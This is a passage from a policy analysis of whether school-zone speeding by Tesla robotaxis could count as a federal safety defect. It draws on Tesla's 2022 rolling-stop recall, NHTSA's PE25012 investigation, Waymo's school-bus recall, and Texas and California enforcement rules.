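NHTSA applied this law to software in a 2016 enforcement bulletin on automated safety technologies. The agency treats software, including updates installed after sale, as vehicle equipment that can have a defect. It considers how likely, frequent and severe the harm could be, and whether the cause is known. Software can present an unreasonable risk before it hurts anyone. The bulletin explains how NHTSA reads the law and does not bind the courts, but it is consistent with the 1977 decisions.

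### Why speeding by a robotaxi could qualify

When a person drives an ordinary Model Y at 35 mph through an active 20 mph school zone, the driver has broken the law, but the car has no defect because the driver set the speed. In a robotaxi, the software sets the speed, so driving at 35 mph there is part of the vehicle's performance.

NHTSA accepted a version of this idea in February 2016, when it agreed in a letter to Google to treat the self-driving system, rather than an occupant, as the "driver" under several vehicle standards. The letter concerned equipment rules, not what counts as a defect. Still, it would be strange to treat the software as the driver under those standards but not when the car speeds past a school.

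Every robotaxi running the same software version may also repeat the same bad driving, whereas a person's bad habit affects only one car. The harm is easy to foresee, since a car going 30 mph instead of 20 may not have enough room to stop for a child.

The argument applies whether the software misses the school zone or exceeds a limit it has correctly identified. Missing the zone looks like an ordinary malfunction. If Tesla deliberately lets the car match faster traffic, the software is working as designed, but the design itself can be defective. Tesla has already recalled one such feature.

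### The rolling-stop recall of 2022

In February 2022 Tesla announced a recall of 53,822 cars because its Full Self-Driving Beta software could deliberately roll through stop signs. Tesla had added the feature in October 2020. It worked only at intersections where every direction has a stop sign, and only under these conditions:

- the car approached at less than 5.6 mph
- it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby
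- every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less

NHTSA met Tesla twice that January to discuss the feature, and Tesla agreed to the recall on 20 January, the day after the second meeting. It then turned the feature off with an over-the-air update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that there were "no safety issues".

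The 2022 recall closely resembles the possibility that robotaxis recognize a school zone's speed limit and exceed it to keep up with traffic. In both cases, Tesla would have built a common illegal habit into the software and considered it safe enough. The robotaxi case looks worse because the recalled cars had a human driver who could brake, and the feature was meant to work only when the car detected nobody nearby. A robotaxi doing 30 mph in an active 20 mph school zone may have no human supervisor, and it would be there when children are most likely to be around.

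The recall is less helpful if the robotaxis fail to recognize the school zone. The 2023 recall is closer to that problem because it partly concerned poor responses to changing speed limits.

Neither recall sets a legal precedent, because Tesla agreed to both and no court decided whether the software had a defect. Tesla may have agreed because sending an update was cheaper than arguing. The 2022 recall does show that NHTSA was willing to press for a recall over a traffic violation without waiting for a crash. It did so again after Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses.

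### Red lights and wrong-way driving under Full Self-Driving

NHTSA is now examining traffic violations by Tesla's software on a much larger scale. On 7 October 2025 it opened PE25012, a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2,882,566 cars with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or its Beta predecessor. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the opening page of the file, lists 58 reports, made up of 44 complaints and 14 crash or media reports. The reports described 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries, but no deaths.

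The reports fall mainly into these groups, with some incidents in more than one:

| Alleged behavior | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going through a red light, or stopping or reading the signal incorrectly | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering or trying to enter the wrong side of a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a lane meant for going straight | 6 | 4 | 1 |

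Four of the six red-light crashes caused injuries. In at least some of the six, the car appeared to stop at the red light and then drive into the intersection before the light changed. NHTSA acknowledged that Tesla had acted to fix the problem at the Maryland intersection where several incidents had happened, but still opened the investigation.

By December 2025 NHTSA had 80 reports, up 38% from 58. Many are unconfirmed allegations, though Electrek (2026) described the change as a 60% jump in "documented violations".

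The agency sent Tesla a long list of questions on 3 December 2025, with answers due on 19 January 2026. Tesla repeatedly asked for more time. In January it told the agency that 8,313 records still needed manual review and that it was also answering two other large requests (NHTSA, 2026). On 20 March, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 17 April to submit the last part of its account of individual crashes. No recall, closure or upgrade to an engineering analysis had turned up by early December 2026, 14 months after the investigation began.

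NHTSA's letter defines the "alleged defect" as cases where the software responds to signals, signs or lane markings in a way that may be a traffic violation, *or* fails to give the driver adequate warning of what it is about to do. A violation alone can therefore meet the definition, which matters for the robotaxis. The definition is only an allegation for Tesla to answer, but NHTSA evidently doesn't think traffic violations fall outside its defect powers.

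NHTSA is more cautious on the opening page of the file, which says that the driver of a car with Full Self-Driving remains fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. The investigation therefore focuses on whether the software's sudden actions prevent the driver from supervising it. NHTSA also asked Tesla whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash. If the driver usually could have, Tesla will have a reasonable defense in PE25012, though it wouldn't have that defense for a driverless robotaxi.

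Some of NHTSA's questions are directly relevant to school zones. It asked how the software resolves conflicts between its map and its cameras. The answer might explain why the car in the Belgian test read the 30 km/h signs but didn't adopt the limit. NHTSA also asked how many miles cars had driven with the system engaged, which would let it calculate a rate per mile.

But PE25012 is unlikely to settle the school-zone petition. Speeding isn't one of the violations NHTSA listed, though the agency could still consider others. The letter covers cars that Tesla made "for sale or lease", which may exclude many robotaxis. According to a March memo from NHTSA, the agency and Tesla also agreed that the company's answers about its tests and software changes would cover only Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

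### How well the objections hold up

Tesla could point out that nobody has reported a school-zone crash. The 1977 decisions and the rolling-stop recall weigh against treating the lack of crashes as decisive, but the braking investigation that NHTSA closed in July 2026 shows that it can still matter. However, the low hazard in that investigation was based on about four years of evidence from 695,000 cars, which is much more reassuring than a lack of school-zone crashes in a small fleet that started carrying passengers in 2025.

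A shortage of reports is a better reason for denying the petition now, because three videos may not establish a significant number of failures. But having too few reports doesn't mean that speeding isn't a defect, and NHTSA could resolve the shortage by asking Tesla for its logs before January.

Tesla could raise a harder objection, suggested by the X-car case, that most human drivers speed in school zones too and a robotaxi doing 28 mph among cars doing 30 has no special fault. Under the 1975 test, a court would look at comparable parts, which suggests comparing Tesla's software with other automated driving systems. If Waymo's cars keep to school-zone limits and Tesla's don't, the speeding would look like a fault in Tesla's software rather than an unavoidable feature of traffic. Tesla's position would be much stronger if the court compared its robotaxis with human drivers, but it would still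 have to explain why copying a dangerous habit is reasonable when the software could avoid it.

States and cities set school-zone limits, and NHTSA can't fine a robotaxi for breaking one, but it can examine whether the car creates an unreasonable risk. The posted limit is evidence of what speed is safe there. Tesla might also argue that traffic law belongs to the states, but stop signs and red lights are matters of state law too, and that didn't prevent the 2022 recall or PE25012.

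The objection does limit the argument. A robotaxi doing 21 mph in a 20 mph zone breaks the law, but it would be hard to show that the extra 1 mph is an unreasonable risk. A car also wouldn't have a safety defect just because it drove at 35 mph past a beacon that was flashing by mistake at midnight. NHTSA would need to show that the violation was dangerous, which is much easier when a car is going 15 mph over the limit during school drop-off.

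Tesla could update the software before NHTSA decides, which might remove the danger and give the agency a reason to spend its time elsewhere. Tesla might still have to file a recall, because a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it even if it has already sent out the fix. In PE25012, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every relevant software change and say whether it would file a recall for each and, if not, why.

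## What happened after Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses

Waymo has already faced much of what Tesla may face over its robotaxis. In 2025 its driverless cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo updated the software and filed a recall, and NHTSA is now investigating whether the update worked. Passing a stopped bus is a different violation from speeding in a school zone, but Waymo's is the closest case to have led to a recall and an investigation of the fix.

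### One video from Atlanta

On 22 September 2025 a school bus in Atlanta stopped to let students off. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended its stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the driver's side. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a driverless Waymo came from a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near the students.

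NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October, 25 days after the incident. The agency acted without a petition, on the basis of a single media report, after discussing the report with Waymo. Insurance Journal reported that the investigation covered about 2,000 cars.

So three videos may be enough to justify an investigation of Tesla. But the Atlanta video was unusually clear evidence, because viewers can see a car passing a bus with its stop arm extended, without working out the car's speed or the speed limit.

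### The cameras on Austin's buses

Austin's school district could count such violations systematically. It installed stop-arm cameras on all its buses in 2016, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. According to an opinion article in School Transportation News, a contractor provides the video, and police confirm the violation before issuing a $300 citation.

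The Atlanta incident prompted the district to review its footage for Waymos. A district police official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers had not reported any violations. Without the cameras, the district might not have known about the violations.

On 20 November, Austin ISD wrote to Waymo that the company's cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the school year began in August. The district had learned of three of these cases in the previous two days, according to the letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). Michigan Public (2025) reported that in one case, a Waymo passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

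The district asked Waymo to stop operating when students usually get on and off buses. Waymo refused because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). School Transportation News reported that the district repeated the request in January 2026, when its count of incidents had reached 24. Atlanta's district made a similar request, according to Education Week (2026).

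Waymo has restricted its cars over another fault. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that the company kept its cars off freeways after they entered closed lanes 11 times, because it had no final fix. Waymo thought it had a final fix for the school bus problem.

By early March the district had issued Waymo 25 tickets. A district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo had paid each one on time, so it must have known what its cars were doing.

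### Why the cars drove on

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a manufacturer files for a recall. Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Those features could defeat the rule about stopping:

1. The car slowed or stopped for a school bus.
2. The software wrongly determined that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
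3. It gave clearing the way priority over waiting.
4. The car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The features already existed when the trouble began with a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and that change caused a fault in another part of the software. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September.

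Koopman pointed out that if a fault is new, the miles the fleet drove on earlier software didn't test for it, which is a problem for safety claims based on mileage. The same applies to Tesla's software.

Waymo's explanation probably doesn't cover every violation in Austin. The district's count began in the first week of classes in August, about a month before the broad deployment. The district had counted 19 violations, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. Some of the other seven violations may not have led to citations that Waymo knew about by then. Otherwise, the violations had at least one other cause.

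### The update came before the recall

Waymo had repaired the fault, as it understood it, before it filed the recall:

- **30 October 2025:** A Waymo safety committee decides to send out an urgent software change.
- **5–17 November:** Waymo installs the update across the fleet in stages.
- **24 November:** NHTSA asks Waymo about the district's letter.
- **2 December:** Waymo's safety board decides to conduct a recall.
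- **5 December:** Waymo announces the recall.
- **10 December:** Waymo files recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles.

The recall came 79 days after the Atlanta incident. It gave a public account of the defect and set out a remedy that NHTSA could hold the company to. It required no further repairs, and Waymo had no customers to notify because it owned every car.

On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating during school-bus hours, whether it had a software fix and, if so, whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Tesla might get similar questions if it updates its robotaxis quietly.

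Waymo reported no collisions from the fault. It said the sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working as the cars passed the buses. That probably made the violations less dangerous than they looked, but Waymo accepted that driving past a stopped bus could increase the risk of a collision.

The district said in its November letter that the updates were "clearly not working", Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported. That was hard to establish so soon, because the 19 videos ran only to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo didn't finish rolling out the updates until the 17th. Some of the cars filmed may still have had the old software.

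The later violations are much better evidence. In December a bus camera recorded another Waymo driving past a stopped school bus, according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). More violations followed in January.

### The remote worker's wrong answer

The best-documented January incident, which had a different cause, happened on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it.

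A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars in the next lane then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the worker answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, and a car behind it did the same.

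Waymo's November update could not have prevented this incident by itself. The update stopped the software from moving the car just to get out of another vehicle's way, but this car waited and requested help, then drove on after a worker gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB has not determined why the worker answered no, or whether the car should have needed help.

NHTSA had recognized before the incident that remote workers might play a role. Less than six weeks earlier, on 3 December, it had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how remote workers and the software decide whether a car may proceed past a stopped bus.

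A second incident, on 14 January, involved a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January and later added another Austin incident, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. As far as public sources show, the board had not announced a probable cause by early December 2026.

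### Whether human drivers do better

On East Oltorf Street, human drivers behaved worse than the Waymo. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, and the Waymo at least stopped before passing. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than people, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

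Waymos accounted for 24 of the more than 7,000 violations in the district's totals, or about one in 290, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The totals don't show whether Waymos did worse than other vehicles, because that depends on what share of the vehicles that encountered stopped buses were Waymos. If that share was also one in 290, Waymos did about as well as everyone else, but if it was one in 2,900, they did ten times worse.

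Koopman thinks the second figure is closer to the truth, with Waymo's rate perhaps ten times that of human drivers. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis. A better one would need the number of times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus. NHTSA requested that number for each car in its December letter.

About 98% of people who get a ticket under the district's program don't get a second. Waymo got 25, but its software drives many cars, so it has far more chances to break the law than one person does. The comparison still shows a limit of ticketing, because a fine may persuade a driver to be more careful, but a robotaxi's behavior changes only if the company changes the software, its instructions to remote workers or where the cars go.

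### Why NHTSA opened a second investigation

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. NHTSA will assess the November 2025 update and look for the causes of the violations that followed it, Claims Journal reported. The query replaced PE25013, which NHTSA had kept open for almost 11 months after the recall.

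NHTSA's reason was that most of the incidents it had identified in PE25013 happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update. The agency treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

By contrast, Austin's school district counted 19 violations from before the update was complete and has publicly reported only about seven since. If NHTSA included all 19, it must have found many later incidents elsewhere, perhaps in other cities or in Waymo's records. Atlanta's public schools recorded six, which would be too few to make up the difference.

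NHTSA's table lists only eight citations from the Austin district. These may be the ones from after the update, since the number is close to seven, but the agency doesn't give their dates.

A majority of incidents after the update doesn't mean that the update achieved nothing. The period after it was much longer than the period before it, and the number of cars may have changed too. Austin's figures allow a rough comparison of rates:

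| | Before the update was complete | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 to 9 March 2026 |
| Weeks of school | about 12 | about 13 |
| New violations | 19 | 6 |
| Violations per week | about 1.5 | about 0.5 |

The rate of illegal passes fell by roughly two-thirds. If the true rate had stayed the same, a drop this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. So the update probably helped in Austin, unless Waymo sharply cut its driving there or the district was slow to count the later cases. But Waymo's cars still illegally passed a school bus every two weeks, which is a problem.

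Responding to the new investigation, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports the claim, specifically about school buses. The Austin incident of 25 March is only just consistent with that wording, because it happened late in the month.

If the claim is right, it is fairly strong evidence of a further improvement in Austin. School was in session for about 20 weeks between late March and early November. At the winter's rate of about one violation every two weeks, the cameras would have caught nine or ten, and the chance of catching none would have been less than 1 in 10,000.

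The claim means less in places without cameras. Reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the car, as Koopman notes, so a lack of citations there could mean nobody was watching. Waymo also doesn't explain in its statement what it changed after March, which NHTSA will need to know to judge whether the improvement will last.

### What carries over to Tesla

Like Tesla's rolling-stop recall, Waymo's dealt with a traffic violation that had caused no known crashes, and the company agreed to it without a court fight. The school-bus and school-zone cases differ in several ways that matter:

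| | Waymo and school buses | Tesla and school zones |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence | one media report of a clear violation | a petition with three videos |
| Outside record | cameras on every Austin district bus | none known |
| Rule | stop, and stay stopped | keep to a limit that applies at certain times |
| Cause | Waymo identified one software fault | unknown |
| Vehicles | 3,067 in the recall | 1,000, by NHTSA's estimate |

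The school bus rule is simpler to enforce than a speed limit. A car that passes a bus's extended stop arm breaks the rule at any speed, and children are likely to be crossing. Speeding varies in severity, and slightly exceeding the limit would be a much weaker case for a recall than the Austin footage of Waymo's cars passing stopped buses.

The biggest difference between the Waymo and Tesla cases is the evidence. Others had made a growing number of recordings of Waymo's cars, which Waymo could not withhold. Nobody appears to be monitoring Tesla's robotaxis in school zones in the same way. Tesla's driverless fleet has also driven far fewer miles than Waymo's, so a fault could easily take longer to come to light.

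NHTSA could get some of the missing evidence by sending Tesla a letter like the one it sent Waymo. In that letter, it asked for video of each violation, including those without a crash, and a brief explanation of the software's decision each time. If a Tesla robotaxi sped past a school, the same information should show whether the software failed to recognize the lower limit or recognized it and exceeded it anyway.

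Waymo fixed one cause, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses for at least one other reason. An update to Tesla's robotaxis could likewise leave a second cause of speeding in place, so NHTSA would need to judge the update by checking the cars' speeds on later trips through active school zones.

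## Who can ticket or suspend a driverless taxi in Texas

Texas police can ticket a robotaxi for speeding past a school without waiting for NHTSA to decide the petition, and a state agency can restrict or suspend the service. They have these powers because states regulate driving, while the federal government regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls through NHTSA. Cities have much less power because Texas bars them from making their own rules for automated vehicles.

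| Who | What they can do about speeding in school zones | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | investigate and order a recall | can't enforce traffic law |
| Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) | restrict, suspend or revoke a company's authorization | must show a danger of serious injury |
| State and local police | ticket the company | an officer has to catch the car speeding |
| City of Austin | set school-zone limits for all vehicles, log complaints, share data, make requests | can't regulate automated vehicles |

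### How police would ticket a car with no driver

Under a 2025 Texas law, *S.B. No. 2807*, an automated driving system is legally the vehicle's operator while it is engaged, including for judging whether the car obeyed traffic law. The citation goes to the company that holds the state authorization for the car, or to the car's owner if the car isn't operating under one. Tesla Robotaxi LLC holds the authorization for Tesla's driverless service.

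The state's advice to police is slightly different. TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) describes the operator as whoever "causes the Automated Driving System to engage", which an officer could misread as meaning a passenger who taps a button to start the ride. The statute takes precedence over an information sheet, so the ticket should still go to Tesla.

The law is less clear about whom police should cite when a remote worker is driving. The citation rule applies while the automated system is engaged, and it may not be engaged when someone is steering remotely. The law also defines a human driver as a person *in* the vehicle. Tesla's remote operators have driven robotaxis into objects at low speed, so the question could come up, though probably not over a car going 30 mph past a school.

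For an ordinary violation, an officer would measure the car's speed, confirm that the school-zone limit was in effect, and look up the car or company on TxDMV's website. Each company must give the state police a plan explaining how to reach its support staff and how to tell whether the automated system is engaged. The statute has no procedure for delivering a ticket to an empty car.

The fine would be at most $200, not counting court costs and school-zone charges. Section 542.401 of the Texas Transportation Code sets that maximum for traffic offenses that have no penalty of their own, including ordinary speeding.

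Since 2007, section 542.2035 of the Texas Transportation Code has barred cities from enforcing speed limits with devices that record a vehicle's speed and photograph it. An officer therefore has to be present when a vehicle speeds. Watching all of Austin's roughly 330 beacon zones while they are active would take more than 1,000 officer-hours per school day.

This is a large part of why speeding is harder to document than passing a school bus, which has its own camera. The ban covers enforcement, so Austin could probably still measure robotaxis' speeds for a traffic study, but it couldn't mail Tesla a ticket based on the results.

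### What Tesla had to certify

Before the 2025 law, TxDMV said it had no direct authority over how automated vehicles operated, Streetsblog USA reported. Companies now need the department's authorization to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but the state could not enforce the requirement until 28 May 2026, 90 days after the last of the detailed rules took effect, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Operating without authorization is a misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense.

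To get one, a company must state that each vehicle:

- is capable of obeying Texas traffic law
- has a device that records data for use after a crash
- has an automated driving system that complies with federal law, including the federal safety standards
- can bring itself to a safe stop if the system fails
- has a Texas title and registration
- has the required insurance

The applicant must also certify that it has given the state police its plan for emergency workers. There is no fee or expiry date, and the law doesn't require a driving test. TxDMV must approve any complete application.

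Tesla Robotaxi LLC has held an authorization since 24 May 2026, four days before the requirement took effect, a TxDMV spokesperson told Axios. The authorization covers the company, so Tesla did not need to get approval for the Cybercab or give the department advance notice. By early September, Tesla had added 45 Cybercabs to its list of authorized vehicles.

The first item on the list matters most for school zones. Tesla has told the state that its cars *can* obey traffic law, which is a weaker promise than saying they always will. A robotaxi that missed one hidden beacon could still be capable of obeying the limit, but the statement would be much harder to defend if the car's software routinely exceeded school-zone limits to match traffic.

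Under the third item, if NHTSA's audit found that the Cybercab didn't meet a federal standard that applies to it, Tesla might also be breaking a Texas condition.

### When the state can suspend the service

TxDMV can immediately suspend a company's authorization for paperwork violations. A company must report material changes to its information within 30 days and supply updated documents on request. The Office of the Texas Governor notes in a letter reviewing the rules that a company has five days to answer such a request or explain why it needs longer. TxDMV could ask Tesla for a new statement that its cars can obey traffic law, but Tesla could satisfy that request just by signing one.

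Suspending a company over dangerous driving takes longer. TxDMV must first determine that a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and that its operation endangers the public. Under the law, a vehicle's operation endangers the public only if it has resulted in serious bodily injury or is likely to. Serious bodily injury is an injury that kills, creates a substantial risk of death, permanently disfigures someone, or causes a lasting loss of a bodily function.

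The procedure then gives the company several chances to avoid a penalty:

1. TxDMV sends the company its evidence and a reasonable deadline for fixing the problem.
2. If the company fixes the problem and explains how, TxDMV takes no further action.
3. If it doesn't, TxDMV issues a decision to restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization.
4. The company has 10 days to request a review, and TxDMV has another 10 to complete it. The penalty starts only when the decision is final.
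5. The company can then request a hearing before the state's administrative court. If the hearing doesn't take place within 60 days of the final decision, the penalty ends automatically.

Whether speeding past schools meets the injury test depends on whether TxDMV applies "likely" to one trip or to many, which the statute doesn't specify. A robotaxi doing 35 mph in an active 20 mph zone could severely injure a child who stepped in front of it. But on most trips no child does, so a single trip is unlikely to cause a serious injury. If the whole fleet did this thousands of times a year, a serious injury might well become likely.

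TxDMV's documents describe the required risk of serious injury differently. The program page uses the statute's wording, "likely to result", while the sheet for police uses "could result". Speeding past a school easily meets the "could result" test, but the statute requires that serious injury be likely.

Since 28 May, the public has been able to file complaints about dangerous driving, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The department says it is unlikely to act on complaints that do not meet the serious-injury standard. Public sources do not show that it had suspended or restricted any company's authorization by early December 2026. They also show no school-zone speeding ticket issued to Tesla.

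### What Austin can do

Texas has barred cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, and the 2025 law kept the ban. A city "may not impose a franchise or other regulation" on their operation. Austin couldn't, for example, require robotaxis to stay away from schools at drop-off time.

Austin police can still enforce ordinary traffic law against robotaxis, and the city can adjust school-zone speed limits and hours as long as they apply to every vehicle. According to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page, staff collect information about incidents that threaten public safety and pass it on to the companies. The city has logged complaints about Tesla's cars and given the company maps of its school zones.

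Austin can also ask a company to change its routes or hours, but the company can refuse, as Waymo did when the school district asked it to stop driving at school-bus times. In June 2025, several state lawmakers asked Tesla to delay its Austin launch until September, when the new law was due to take effect, but Tesla launched in June anyway.

### California's notices to companies

In California, police can report a driverless car's traffic violations to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which controls the company's permit. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an alleged violation has been able to issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance". The DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. The officer can tell the car's remote operator about the notice and leave it where the car's registration papers are kept, or send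 it to the company later. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the driving as potentially dangerous. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

The DMV then reviews the incident and decides what the company must fix, a spokesman told the Miami Herald. Texas law, by contrast, does not require companies to report their tickets to TxDMV. If police in three Texas cities each ticketed a robotaxi for speeding past a school, the department might not learn of the pattern unless someone complained.

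It is too early to say how well the notices work, and no count of them has turned up. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Public accounts of the ban don't attribute it to the notices. On 5 November three of the cars had entered a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another had tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic.

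That was six days after the first November incident, although similar ones had happened in May. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone. In Texas, TxDMV would have had to give Waymo time to correct the problem first, and might have struggled to show that serious injury was likely. California also demands more before it lifts the restriction. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

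The order also affected Texas. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway driving in its other markets, including Austin. Tesla might likewise change its software everywhere if one state required a change, but its robotaxis operated only in Texas and Florida in September 2026, so California cannot force a change in the same way.

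### Local control, fines and suspensions

The best argument for one statewide rule is that a company would struggle if each city had its own permit, insurance terms and vehicle requirements. A city might also use its rules to keep robotaxis out.

The argument is weaker for school zones. Speed limits and hours already differ between cities, and every driver has to follow them. A local rule that kept robotaxis off certain streets for three hours a day would be one more restriction for companies to add to their maps. Cities also hear about problems first but can't act on them, while the state acts only when serious injury is likely. Many dangerous driving habits could therefore go uncorrected.

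Fines alone probably won't change a large company's behavior. In the earlier example, 1,000 robotaxis that sped on 1% of their passes through active school zones would commit 3,600 violations in a school year. If police caught every one, the maximum fines would total $720,000. If they caught one in a hundred, which still seems optimistic, Tesla would owe at most $7,200.

Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco also suggest that small fines may do little to deter a robotaxi company. Waymo received 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines since January 2025 came to nearly $1 million, or about $120 each. But Waymo's service also grew a lot, so the number of tickets per trip may not have risen, and a company may accept parking fines as a cost of doing business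 while taking speeding more seriously.

Tickets are still useful as records because each one gives a date, a place and usually a speed, which is more than NHTSA's public file on Tesla contains. Paid tickets can also show that a company knew about a problem, as Waymo's school-bus tickets did.

Suspension would be a drastic response to a fault that might affect only a few streets. Tesla had more than 200 robotaxis running without safety monitors in September, according to a tracking site that the Texas Tribune (2026) cites. A restriction would often fit better, such as keeping the cars out of active school zones until Tesla fixes the software. TxDMV can impose one, but must first meet the same serious-injury test as for a suspension. A lower threshold for restrictions would make the law more useful near schools.

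Another option is a larger fine for specific conduct. In 2026, California adopted a rule that penalizes robotaxi companies when their cars block emergency workers for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Texas could similarly penalize companies whose cars speed in school zones, though police would still have to catch the cars.

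A June 2026 poll found support in Texas for tougher measures. Between 72% and 79% of respondents favored mandatory fines when automated driving technology malfunctions, according to FOX 4's *Poll* (2026). Majorities also thought the state should revoke Tesla's authorization until the company shows that its service is safe:

| City | Consider automated vehicles safe | Would revoke Tesla's authorization for now |
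|---|---|---|
| Austin | 36% | 73% |
| Dallas | 25% | 60% |
| Houston | 22% | 65% |

The poll covered only these three cities, and FOX 4 doesn't give the sample size or the exact questions. The poll's sponsor, Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States (SAVE-US), campaigns for stricter rules and has publicized support for requiring lidar, a laser sensor, alongside cameras. That requirement would be a problem for Tesla's camera-based design. Even with only 200 respondents per city, the random error would be about 7 percentage points, so all three majorities would remain majorities. The wording is a bigger concern, because mentioning Tesla's crashes before asking the question could have changed the answers a lot.

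Texas law doesn't allow what those majorities wanted. TxDMV has to show that the cars are dangerous before it can suspend the service, and Tesla doesn't have to prove that they are safe. Lawmakers could change that in the regular session that starts in January 2027, and a state senate committee has been studying how the 2025 law is working. *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026), testimony to that committee from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in August that three months was too short to judge the program. It asked lawmakers to have the state collect good data first, especially on how TxDMV handles complaints about serious danger. That is sensible, but those complaints would leave out most speeding near schools, so the state would also need to collect data on tickets and less serious reports.
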